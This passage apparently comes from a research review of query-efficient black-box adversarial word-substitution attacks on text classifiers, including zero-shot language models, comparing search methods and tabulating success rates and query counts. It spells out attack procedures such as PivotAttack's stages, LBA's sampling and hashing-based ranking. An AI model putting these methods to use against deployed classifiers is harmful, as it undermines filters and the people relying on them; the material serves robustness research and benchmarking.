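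| IMDB | 5.6%, 83.2 | 5.2%, 84.7 | 5.0%, 84.0 | 3.6%, 89.2 |

The better order explains only a little of this lead. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues added this order to LeapAttack and attacked a CNN, the share of words changed fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset. The benefit of the estimated direction varies by dataset. Choosing synonyms at random instead raised the share of words changed from 8.8% to 11.3% on AG News, but only from 11.2% to 11.7% on MR.

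### Starting from the original text

*LimeAttack* (2023) drops the random start and searches from the original text, on the grounds that a random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the final text, and that improving that text takes many queries. It finds the important words with LIME, which masks random groups of words, records the labels, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. Masking several words at once flips the label more often than swapping one, so this partly avoids the problem that Yu and colleagues saw in starting from the original. A beam search then looks for the best combination of substitutes.

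LIME scores each word separately. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", neither "hard" nor "resist" is positive alone, but together they make the sentence positive. PivotAttack, which Liang and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for such groups. It calls a group of words a pivot set if keeping them intact is enough to hold the prediction in place:

retention(S) = share of texts that keep their label when the words in S stay and random other words are masked

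The attack proceeds in four stages:

1. Mask random words in the original a few times. If the label almost never changes, give up on the text and save the remaining queries.
2. Start with an empty set. Estimate the retention of every set that adds one word, and keep the best.
3. Continue adding words until retention reaches 0.85 or this stage has used 80% of the query budget.
4. Replace the pivot words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, preferring those that keep the text most similar to the original. If queries remain, move on to the other words in order of their estimated retention.

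For "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" had the highest retention but fell short of the threshold. Adding "character" was enough.

Estimating retention uses up queries, so PivotAttack treats step 2 as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. It samples most where the estimates are too uncertain to separate the leading set from its closest competitor. The bandit algorithm guarantees that the chosen set's retention is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the guarantee is only that retention is within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15. This is almost meaningless because retention lies between 0 and 1.

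The reasoning also has a gap, because words that are enough to hold the label in place may not flip it when replaced. In "a terrible film", keeping "terrible" probably holds the label at negative, but replacing it with "awful" or "dreadful" doesn't flip it. The attack also has to change "film", which is not in the pivot set.

In PivotAttack's tests, the pivot set seemed to help moderately. Against an LSTM on MR, with 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 50.6% of the sentences, compared with 46.0% when the set was chosen at random. PivotAttack also varies its limit on changed words with the remaining budget, starting from a base of 10%. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10%, the success rate was 47.2%, slightly below LimeAttack's 48.3% in the same setting.

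### PivotAttack's results at 100 queries

Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven other label-only attacks, including TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker and LimeAttack. The table gives PivotAttack's success rate in percent with 100 queries per text, with the best rival's rate in brackets. The zero-shot models are general language models that received only a written instruction to classify the text, with no training on the task.

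| Victim model | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon reviews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.9 (12.9) | 44.5 (43.2) | 51.5 (48.8) | 19.0 (19.0) | 46.4 (43.6) |
| LSTM | 16.8 (14.5) | 42.3 (41.9) | 50.6 (48.3) | 18.6 (18.5) | 37.8 (36.5) |
| BERT | 9.7 (9.7) | 39.7 (39.0) | 47.5 (41.3) | 15.5 (16.3) | 30.6 (27.2) |
| DistilBERT | 8.6 (8.4) | 37.1 (36.8) | 33.5 (28.7) | 11.7 (11.5) | 32.4 (27.8) |
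| ALBERT, another compact BERT | 11.7 (11.6) | 41.0 (40.5) | 39.4 (38.6) | 15.4 (15.3) | 51.1 (47.0) |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8 (38.6) | 88.7 (87.5) | 62.2 (60.3) | 34.9 (34.0) | 54.6 (53.8) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1 (14.1) | 93.5 (93.1) | 44.1 (43.1) | 21.8 (23.7) | 52.6 (49.6) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9 (3.7) | 46.2 (45.8) | 32.1 (30.0) | 6.5 (6.3) | 29.6 (26.8) |

PivotAttack had the highest success rate in 35 of the 40 settings, but its lead was under two percentage points in 22 of those. When attacking BERT on sentence pairs, it succeeded on 25.8% of SNLI and 47.7% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset drawn from more varied sources. LimeAttack succeeded on 25.3% and 46.4%.

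The very high attack success rates against the zero-shot models on Yahoo questions don't mean much. Before the attack, Gemma 3 sorted only 19.6% of the questions into the correct one of ten categories, and Qwen2.5 only 23.7%. The attack therefore reversed around 200 correct answers in 1,000 questions, and many of those answers were probably close to guesses. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to 64.0% and halved the attack's success rate. Both models are also small. Gemma 3 has 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 has 1.5 billion.

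Liang and colleagues used only SST-2 sentences of more than ten tokens, because shorter ones left too little room for changes, so the SST-2 rates don't describe the whole dataset. They also excluded inputs that Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5 refused to answer, so the rates for these models cover only texts they classified. If refusals are more common for hostile or garbled text, the excluded inputs may differ from the rest in how easily an attack changes the model's answer.

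### Sampling under small budgets

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, return to the random start but change how the repair proceeds. They argue that earlier attacks settle one word at a time and gradually lose access to good combinations. LBA keeps every position from the random start open to change throughout:

1. Pick one of these positions at random and put in a random synonym.
2. Without querying the model, compare the promise of the new text with that of the current one, and decide at random whether to accept it. Better texts have a higher chance.
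3. If the text fails this test, discard it at no cost. Otherwise, make it the current text and query the model.
4. If it fools the model, try to restore original words, and add to the count of flips for the position that changed.

This is a version of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution too complex to list. The promise of a text is the product of two numbers, the first of which depends on how often changes at that position have flipped the predicted label so far. The second is a weighted sum of the reduction in changed words (0.50), similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). As printed, the fluency term grows as the text becomes less fluent, which is probably a mistake in the formula.

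The table shows the results against BERT at three budgets per dataset. Guo and colleagues gave all the label-only attacks the same random start, so these attacks share one success rate. The last column gives the lowest share of words changed by any of the four earlier attacks (the label-only genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack).

| Dataset | Queries | Success | Changed by LBA | Changed by best earlier attack |
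|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| AG News | 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp | 400 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
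| IMDB | 700 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

LBA's lead is widest at the smallest budgets, and on MR and AG News it shrinks to about two points at the largest. Guo and colleagues chose the weights by trying six settings on MR with 100 queries, so the 12.4% in that test is a tuned result. This tuning can't explain the much larger leads on Yelp and IMDB.

At the smallest budgets, the success rates against an LSTM and a CNN were 94.4% and 95.1% on MR, 77.4% and 81.9% on AG News, 97.8% and 96.8% on Yelp, and 98.8% and 99.6% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues also attacked three large language models at the smallest budgets. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words LBA changed.

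| Victim model | MR, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| GPT-4o (a version of GPT-4o mini) | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

A 22.3% change is about 34 words in a Yelp review of average length, so the successful attacks on GPT-4o reworded a substantial part of the text.

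These results suggest that in a label-only attack, flipping the label is easier than making the change small enough for a reader to accept. Within 50 queries, random substitution flipped BERT's label on 90.7% of the MR sentences, while TextFooler, which has access to the model's probabilities, succeeded on only 13.7%. TextFooler uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, and its filters reject many substitutes that a random start would accept.

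Ten volunteers labelled 50 changed texts from each attack. On MR, with 100 queries, their labels matched the original labels for 70.4% of LBA's texts and 62.8% of the label-only genetic attack's. On IMDB, with 700 queries, the figures were 90.6% and 64.4%. Maheshwary and colleagues had reported 96% on IMDB for the genetic attack, which could take thousands of queries to repair its texts.

### Why the success rates don't compare

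Four studies report results for TextHoaxer against BERT on MR, and their success rates range from 37.0% to 98.8%.

| Study | Queries per text | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 800 | 98.8% | 11.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 67.1% | 11.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | 93.6% | 16.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | 37.0% | 4.9% |

The last two rows have the same query budget, but their success rates differ by 57 points. Guo and colleagues count any flipped label as a success, however many words changed, and their successful attacks changed three or four words on average. Liang and colleagues' successful attacks changed about one word in an 18-word sentence, which suggests a much stricter limit. Yu and colleagues allowed the most queries, but their 25% limit on changed words and short synonym lists kept the success rate down.

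When an experiment limits the number of changed words, the query budget affects the success rate because an attack must restore enough of the original words to meet the limit. A random start that replaces 39% of a 152-word Yelp review changes about 59 words. Testing each restoration once takes 59 queries, and restoring the words in order can take almost as many again, so a budget of 100 queries can run out first. PivotAttack and LimeAttack avoid this problem by starting from the original text. The label-only genetic attack succeeded on 6.4% of Yelp reviews against BERT with 100 queries in tests by Liang and colleagues, and on 57.1% with 2,000 queries in tests by Yu and colleagues. The two studies differ in other ways, so the budget can't account for the whole gap.

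Changing the query budget can also reverse which of two attacks changes fewer words. On Yelp, TextHoaxer changed slightly fewer than LeapAttack at 1,000 queries (9.6% against 9.9%), but LeapAttack changed far fewer once both had stopped improving (6.0% against 9.3%). Results for the same attack can also differ between papers. Ye and colleagues report that LeapAttack, their own method, changed 10.4% of the words on MR after 750 queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for HQA-Attack, report 14.6% after 1,000.

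## How much of the success rate comes from the search method

TextHoaxer's success rate varied by more than 60 points between studies, although its search method was the same each time. Yoo and colleagues found that several well-known papers compared attacks with different search spaces and credited the whole difference to the search method. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the 2018 genetic attack, but TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reported that their sampling attack beat the genetic attack, but they left out the constraints that the genetic attack used to preserve meaning.

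Recent work still has this problem. In 2026, Singh and colleagues argued for a genetic algorithm on the grounds that earlier attacks mostly use local or other single-point searches, but their comparison with BAE changed both the search method and the search space. A fair test would change the search method and keep the substitutes and constraints fixed.

### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues ran such a test in 2020, using ten versions of the searches described above in each of three search spaces.

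| Substitutes | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding | Word similarity of at least 0.9, BERTScore of at least 0.9, same part of speech |
| HowNet | BERTScore of at least 0.9, same part of speech |
| WordNet | Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9, same part of speech |

(BERTScore measures how well the words of two texts match, using the vectors that BERT gives them in context.)

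No search could change a word twice or replace a stop word. Texts produced by crossover in the genetic algorithm and the swarm search also had to meet the constraints, so all the searches chose from the same set of possible texts.

The victim models were BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. The attacks had no query limit. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. Ranked greedy search uses masking to order the words.

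| Victim model and dataset | Substitutes | Ranked greedy | Plain greedy | Beam, width 8 | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | Embedding | 33.2%, 187 | 39.5%, 810 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 37.6%, 5,098 | 47.2%, 20,279 |
| BERT, Yelp | HowNet | 92.3%, 344 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 96.6%, 62,346 |
| BERT, Yelp | WordNet | 55.3%, 232 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 74.9%, 28,971 |
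| BERT, MR | Embedding | 17.8%, 28 | 20.6%, 35 | 21.8%, 175 | 21.8%, 516 | 21.8%, 2,413 |
| BERT, MR | HowNet | 53.6%, 58 | 78.6%, 214 | 81.2%, 632 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 82.4%, 2,039 |
| BERT, MR | WordNet | 55.6%, 40 | 59.4%, 69 | 65.8%, 303 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 65.4%, 2,078 |
| BERT, SNLI | Embedding | 19.3%, 22 | 19.8%, 7 | 20.1%, 18 | 20.0%, 78 | 20.1%, 1,248 |
| BERT, SNLI | HowNet | 85.1%, 47 | 87.3%, 77 | 89.4%, 125 | 89.0%, 477 | 89.1%, 398 |
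| BERT, SNLI | WordNet | 47.3%, 30 | 49.6%, 19 | 52.6%, 49 | 52.2%, 250 | 51.9%, 975 |
| LSTM, Yelp | Embedding | 49.3%, 133 | 53.0%, 682 | 53.5%, 4,516 | 51.3%, 5,212 | 54.9%, 17,647 |
| LSTM, Yelp | HowNet | 95.2%, 222 | 98.2%, 2,611 | 98.6%, 13,643 | 98.3%, 7,408 | 98.8%, 34,659 |
| LSTM, Yelp | WordNet | 75.8%, 204 | 80.0%, 982 | 82.3%, 6,240 | 78.5%, 7,245 | 84.4%, 17,145 |
| LSTM, MR | Embedding | 35.8%, 27 | 38.4%, 29 | 38.6%, 127 | 39.0%, 375 | 39.0%, 1,592 |
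| LSTM, MR | HowNet | 81.0%, 51 | 87.6%, 187 | 88.8%, 427 | 88.6%, 949 | 89.0%, 795 |
| LSTM, MR | WordNet | 72.0%, 36 | 74.2%, 59 | 76.0%, 222 | 76.0%, 730 | 76.6%, 1,179 |

For BERT on Yelp with embedding neighbours, switching from ranked greedy search to the swarm raises the success rate by 14 points, from 33.2% to 47.2%. Changing the swarm's search space from embedding neighbours to HowNet substitutes adds another 49 points, for a rate of 96.6%. Ranked greedy search with HowNet reaches 92.3%, nearly twice the swarm's rate with embedding neighbours, and it takes 344 queries instead of 20,279.

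The other models and datasets mostly follow the same pattern. The swarm beats ranked greedy search by an average of 8 points over the 15 cases. Switching the swarm from embedding neighbours to HowNet adds an average of 55 points over the five model-dataset pairs. Some of that gain comes from a looser constraint, because only the embedding space has a minimum word similarity.

BERT on MR with HowNet is the main exception. Changing only the search method raises the success rate from 53.6% to 82.4%, a gain of 29 points. Plain greedy search achieves 25 of those points with only 214 queries, so the gain reflects the weakness of a fixed ranking more than the strength of the swarm. This is probably because the BERTScore limit allows only a few changes to a short sentence. If ranked greedy search uses them on words that the model relies on but that have no damaging substitutes, it can't change anything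 else. PWWS, whose ranking takes the substitutes into account, reached 73.6%. The effect also depends on the victim model, since the same change of search added only 8 points against the LSTM.

### What the expensive searches add

The swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight, but it needed 6.3 times as many queries. That ratio excludes BERT on SNLI with embedding neighbours, where the swarm made 69 times as many queries for the same success rate. Nearly all of the swarm's advantage comes from Yelp, where it led by 2.8 points on average. In the other nine cases, its average lead was 0.1 points.

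The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one case, against the LSTM on MR with embedding neighbours, by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 texts. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 cases. The four exceptions were all on Yelp, where beam search is slow.

Beam search also changed the fewest words. Yoo and colleagues compared the searches only on texts that every search had attacked successfully, which avoids favouring methods that succeed only on easy texts. For BERT on Yelp with embedding neighbours, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, the genetic algorithm 5.1%, and ranked greedy search and the swarm about 6.5% each. The changes also made the texts less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by 20% with beam search and by 47% with the swarm.

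PWWS, which falls between the two kinds of greedy search, had an average success rate about 1.5 points below that of plain greedy search, yet it used more queries in eight cases, all on short texts. Ranking words by their gradients requires access to the model's internals, but ranking them by masking did at least as well in 12 of the 15 cases.

### Swapping the search inside TextFooler

In a narrower experiment, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's substitutes and constraints, replaced only its search with the genetic algorithm, and attacked BERT on 1,000 MR sentences. They repeated the comparison with a stricter version of those constraints.

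| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Ranked greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Ranked greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its more lenient constraints. But under the lenient constraints, the genetic algorithm needed more than 40 times as many queries for a gain of 3.9 points. It needed over 160 times as many for a gain of 1.4 points under the stricter constraints, where most attacks fail and a failed genetic search runs through every generation.

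The 3.9-point gain from changing the search method is also smaller than the 4.5-point difference between two versions of the same attack. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues published imply a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler against BERT on MR, while the version that Morris and colleagues ran in TextAttack reached 91.1%.

This experiment is consistent with the benchmark because the two compare the genetic algorithm with different methods. Yoo and colleagues call it generally worse than beam search, a simpler method, whereas Morris and colleagues compared it with ranked greedy search. In the benchmark, the genetic algorithm also beat TextFooler's deletion ranking in 14 of 15 cases, by an average of 5.8 points. The lead was 4.8 points for BERT on MR with embedding neighbours, the setting closest to the swap experiment.

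Plain greedy search comes closer to matching the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in ten cases and the lower rate in five, and all five were on Yelp. Choosing positions at random probably works badly in a long review where only a few words matter.

### When random choices are enough

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger and colleagues set out to improve the search and ended up questioning whether the standard tests needed a search method. They adapted a method from image attacks that estimates a gradient by making small changes and measuring their effect on the score. Their version tries several neighbours of a word and takes the vector from the word to each neighbour in the embedding space. It adds up these vectors, weighted by how much each neighbour changed the score, and moves to the real word nearest to where the sum points.

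They compared this method with four much simpler ones. The random baseline goes through the words once in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it if the score rises. Another baseline always tries the closest permitted neighbour, and a third always tries the farthest. The fourth keeps making random passes until the label flips or it reaches a query limit. It may also replace a word more than once, so its search space is somewhat larger than the others'.

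The table shows success rates and query counts against BERT on MR at three levels of constraint. The strict level uses the benchmark's embedding space. The loose level lowers both similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7. The last column has no constraints except that replacements must come from each word's 50 nearest neighbours.

| Search | Strict | Loose | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour, one pass | 11.1%, 5 | 27.0%, 9 | 55.5%, 13 |
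| Random neighbour, one pass | 11.5%, 5 | 33.6%, 9 | 68.3%, 12 |
| Farthest neighbour, one pass | 12.3%, 5 | 36.1%, 8 | 78.3%, 11 |
| Random neighbours, repeated passes | 17.3%, 15 | 63.9%, 18 | 98.7%, 16 |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4%, 33 | 60.5%, 66 | 97.9%, 119 |
| Ranked greedy (masking) | 17.8%, 30 | 78.2%, 67 | 99.6%, 154 |
| Plain greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 84.6%, 209 | 100%, 1,112 |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 90.2%, 933 | 100%, 2,504 |

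Under the strict constraints, repeated random choice comes within 4.5 points of beam search's success rate because there are so few possible texts to search. The embedding contains 65,713 words, and at a similarity of 0.9 the average word has only 0.72 neighbours. Most words have none, and the rest have 2.63 on average. If these averages held for ordinary sentences, a 20-word sentence would have about five replaceable words and several hundred possible changed texts, many of which the other constraints would remove. On SNLI, beam search needed only 18 queries on average.

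Without constraints, almost any persistent search succeeds because so many of the candidate texts fool the model. Berger and colleagues concluded that the benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods.

Their results at the loose level, reported only in an appendix, qualify that conclusion. Beam search succeeded on 90.2% of the MR sentences, 26 points more than repeated random choice and 12 points more than ranked greedy search. The gaps were smaller on SNLI, where beam search succeeded on 90.1%, ranked greedy search on 88.1% and repeated random choice on 84.5%. A better search helps most when successful adversarial texts exist but are uncommon, which was also the case for BERT on MR with HowNet.

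The search method also affects how many words an attack changes, even where every method succeeds. Without constraints, repeated random choice changed 37.5% of the words in MR sentences, while plain greedy search changed 9.2%. A 25% limit on changed words would rule out many of the random attack's successes.

Several differences in success rate between search methods are no larger than the differences between reruns of the same experiment. In the strict setting on MR, PWWS succeeded on 21.0% of texts in Yoo and colleagues' tests and 18.6% in Berger and colleagues' tests. PWWS is deterministic, so the gap can't come from randomness in the search, but it may come from a change in the software.

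Search mattered more in *JevAdvBench* (2026), which benchmarks attacks on a different kind of target, decision models. A generator's first proposal flipped 13.1% of decisions, while a full search, which had a larger budget, flipped 43.2%.

### Success at a fixed query budget

A success rate with unlimited queries doesn't show how many queries the search used. An average query count can also be misleading if it covers only successful attacks, because a method that stops early on difficult texts will seem efficient. A better comparison sets the same query limit for every search method and measures the share of texts for which each one changes the classifier's label within that limit.

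Yoo and colleagues plotted this share for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. Ranked greedy search led at small budgets on Yelp and MR, but plain greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. Plain greedy search does worse at small budgets because it compares all the single swaps before making its first change. With three substitutes per word, that takes 456 queries for a 152-word review, which is more than a budget of 400 allows.

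Ranking isn't worthwhile on very short texts. Masking each word in turn takes about one query per word, and on SNLI a search that starts testing substitutes immediately can flip the label with fewer. For the same reason, even a random order did better than masking at the smallest query budgets. The best search therefore depends on the budget and the length of the text. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or limited time, and beam search or particle swarm optimization otherwise.

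Researchers have since tried to match the success rate of a thorough search with far fewer queries. For attacks that see only the classifier's predicted label, Liang and colleagues tested six budgets from 50 to 500 queries, and PivotAttack kept its lead as the budget grew. For attacks that can see the classifier's scores, the main approaches are to avoid testing near-duplicates, predict the scores of untested texts, or reuse queries from earlier attacks.

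### Hashing with attention

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, reduce the number of queries needed to rank the words. Their method has two parts, each of which scores every word.

The first score comes from a separate attention model, which weights each word by how much it contributes to the model's own prediction. This model was trained on a different dataset from the victim's, for example on Yelp for an attack on IMDB. It scores the whole text in one pass, without querying the victim.

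The second score estimates how much damage a word's substitutes can do. PWWS would test all of them, but many produce nearly the same text. Maheshwary and colleagues turn each changed text into a vector with a sentence encoder, then sort the vectors into groups by locality-sensitive hashing:

1. Draw five random directions in the vector space.
2. For each direction, record 1 if the text's vector points to the same side and 0 if it points to the opposite side.
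3. Put texts with the same five digits in one group.
4. Query the victim with one random text from each group, and take the largest drop in the true class's probability as the word's score.

Two vectors at an angle θ land in the same group with probability

(1 − θ ÷ π)^5

so two texts 18 degrees apart match 59% of the time. If 14 substitutes fall into three groups, the attack makes three queries instead of 14. It repeats the hashing 15 times and keeps the result with the fewest groups. Maheshwary and colleagues quote a bound on how often similar texts end up in different groups, but the bound covers the chance that two texts fail to match in all 15 rounds. It says less about the single round that the attack keeps.

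The search orders the words by the product of the two scores and is otherwise a ranked greedy search. The table gives success rates and query counts for attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews. Each row uses the search space of the older attack.

| Older attack | With its own search | With hashing and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 93.2%, 73,307 | 91.6%, 554 |
| 2018 genetic attack | 85.0%, 6,078 | 84.4%, 274 |
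| PWWS | 93.8%, 1,014 | 92.6%, 366 |
| TextFooler | 94.6%, 810 | 93.2%, 546 |

The new search lost less than two points in each row. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it did much better than the older searches. In the PWWS search space, it succeeded on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best of them, and on at least 100 more of 500 Yelp reviews against BERT.

Tests with parts of the method switched off suggest that most of the savings in queries come from not testing every substitute in advance, rather than from the ranking. On IMDB, in the PWWS search space, the method needed 508 queries with a random order and 563 with the ranking, while PWWS needed 1,584. The ranking did raise the success rate from 90.5% to 96.4% and lower the share of words changed from 13.3% to 7.5%.

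However, the attacker needs labelled data for a similar task to train the attention model and must run the sentence encoder on every possible swap. Running time fell by 50% on average, while queries fell by 75%.

Researchers are still looking for ways to rank words with fewer queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, by Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, builds on BinarySelect, which removes half of the text at a time and follows the half that affects the classifier's output more until one word is left. In a 200-word review, this finds an influential word in about 16 queries instead of 200. But it has to continue the search for each further word, and it can miss important ones. Hybrid Select divides the text into several segments or into sentences, and switches to testing single words once a segment is short enough. Dynamic Select uses a validation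 set to choose the number of segments that works best for texts of each length.

They report query reductions of up to 25.8%, but their example uses BinarySelect as the baseline, with queries against DistilBERT on IMDB falling from 484 to 362. The standard method, word-by-word ranking, needed 425, so the reduction relative to it was 15%. Against Llama 3, the newest model tested, the best version needed 415 queries and word-by-word ranking needed 430, and both had a 98% success rate.

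### Predicting the score of untested texts

Every query shows something about similar texts that the attacker hasn't tried. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use this information through Bayesian optimisation. Their attack fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the texts it has already tested. For any other text, this model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The predictions rest on a formula for how closely the scores of two texts should agree:

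agreement = constant × product of e^(−1/β) over the positions where the texts differ

Each position has its own β, which the attack estimates from earlier queries. Changing the word at a position with β = 10 reduces the agreement by only 10%, so it should hardly affect the score. At β = 0.5, a change reduces the agreement by 86%. The β values therefore rank the words by importance, and this ranking improves with every query, whereas TextFooler and PWWS fix their rankings at the start.

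The attack considers texts one word away from the best text so far and queries those with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a text should beat the current best score, counting any shortfall as zero. The method resembles local search, except that it queries only the most promising neighbours. It chooses varied batches to avoid redundant queries. To keep the calculations manageable, it splits long texts into blocks and fits the model to a sample of earlier queries. After the label flips, it keeps searching for a successful text with fewer changes.

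The table gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the number of queries for BERT on IMDB. The averages include queries from failed attacks.

| Substitutes | Rival search | Rival's result | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | 97.6%, 4.5%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 4.1%, 449 |
| WordNet | Hashing and attention | 96.3%, 5.3%, 557 | 98.9%, 4.8%, 372 |
| Embedding | TextFooler | 99.1%, 8.6%, 712 | 99.6%, 6.1%, 339 |
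| Embedding | Hashing and attention | 98.5%, 5.0%, 770 | 99.8%, 4.9%, 413 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 100%, 3.8%, 113,343 | 100%, 3.3%, 352 |
| HowNet | Hashing and attention | 98.7%, 3.2%, 640 | 99.8%, 3.0%, 411 |

Success rates on IMDB were already close to 100%, so Bayesian optimisation mainly reduced the number of queries. On AG News with WordNet substitutes, it raised the success rate against BERT from PWWS's 57.1% to 77.4%. It changed an average of 17.8% of the words, compared with 18.3% for PWWS, but these averages cover different sets of texts. On the 262 texts that both attacks flipped, Bayesian optimisation had a clearer advantage, changing 14.0% of the words compared with 17.8% for PWWS.

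On MR, Bayesian optimisation and the swarm had the same success rate against each of the three victim models (90.9% for BERT). This suggests that both methods found an adversarial example for nearly every text that had one in the search space. The swarm used 6,299 queries per text, while Bayesian optimisation used 403. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with plain greedy or beam search, which had come close to the swarm's success rate with far fewer queries in the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues.

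Much of the remaining query count comes from reducing the number of changes. With WordNet substitutes, the full attack on BERT used 94 queries per MR sentence. When Lee and colleagues switched off this final stage, the attack used 25 queries and had the same success rate of 88.3%.

### Reusing queries from earlier texts

Attacks usually start from scratch on each text. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, keep a record of all earlier queries, including the failures. They train a logistic regression, a statistical classifier, to predict from a query's words whether the query fooled the victim model. The attack then ranks words by the classifier's weights, so it no longer has to rank them by deleting each one and querying the victim model.

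The attack also saves queries when choosing substitutes. Once a swap lowers the true class's probability, the attack records the direction in the embedding space from the old word to the new one. For the next word, it tests only the neighbours that lie in roughly the same direction.

Adding the method to TextFooler's greedy search against BERT cut the number of queries from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG News. After-attack accuracy stayed the same or fell, but the share of words changed on AG News rose from 22.0% to 26.6%. The new ranking alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction on IMDB, bringing queries down to 430.

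Li and Yang report an overall 3- to 30-fold reduction in queries, but the reduction for greedy search was only 1.8- to 2.8-fold. The 30-fold figure comes from a genetic attack on IMDB, where queries fell from 6,493 to 212 and after-attack accuracy fell from 45.7% to 13.6%. They took the baseline figures from another paper, and their own version used a population of about five, up to about 140 generations and a different way of choosing words. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reusing queries.

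The savings also depend on attacking many texts in a row, since there are no earlier queries to learn from when attacking the first one. Li and Yang attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset.

### Changing a model's explanation

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared genetic and greedy search for small rewordings that change the explanation of a prediction but not the predicted class. LIME, the word-ranking method in LimeAttack, explains a prediction by listing the words that contributed most to it. If a few synonyms can reorder this list, the explanation isn't reliable.

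With no label flip to mark success, an attack counted as successful when the similarity between the old and new lists fell to a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. Nine similarity measures and four thresholds gave 36 combinations for each dataset. The datasets were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 words, with about 20 texts from each.

The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in 40 of the 72 comparisons, greedy search had the higher rate in 14, and they tied in 18. The genetic algorithm's advantage was largest on the symptom descriptions. Under a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, it reached the 30% threshold on 45% of the texts, compared with 9% for greedy search. Greedy search did slightly better under several other measures.

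The genetic algorithm took about 3.5 times as long per text as the greedy search, although it had a population of only ten and ran for at most ten generations. The greedy search may have been a weak baseline, because it ordered words by how much each affected the classifier's prediction, while the attack was meant to change the explanation.

The samples are too small for most of the individual differences in success rate to mean much, and the two searches apparently attacked different sets of texts. The success rates on tweets are consistent with samples of 17 texts for the genetic algorithm and 20 for greedy search. On the symptom descriptions, most of the rates are consistent with 20 texts for the genetic algorithm and 23 for greedy search.

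Burger and Walter mainly wanted to find smaller rewordings, but the evidence that the genetic algorithm does this is weaker. The average share of words changed was similar for the two methods. In one comparison on the symptom descriptions, the smallest successful change was three words for the genetic algorithm and seven for greedy search, but greedy search had succeeded on only one text.

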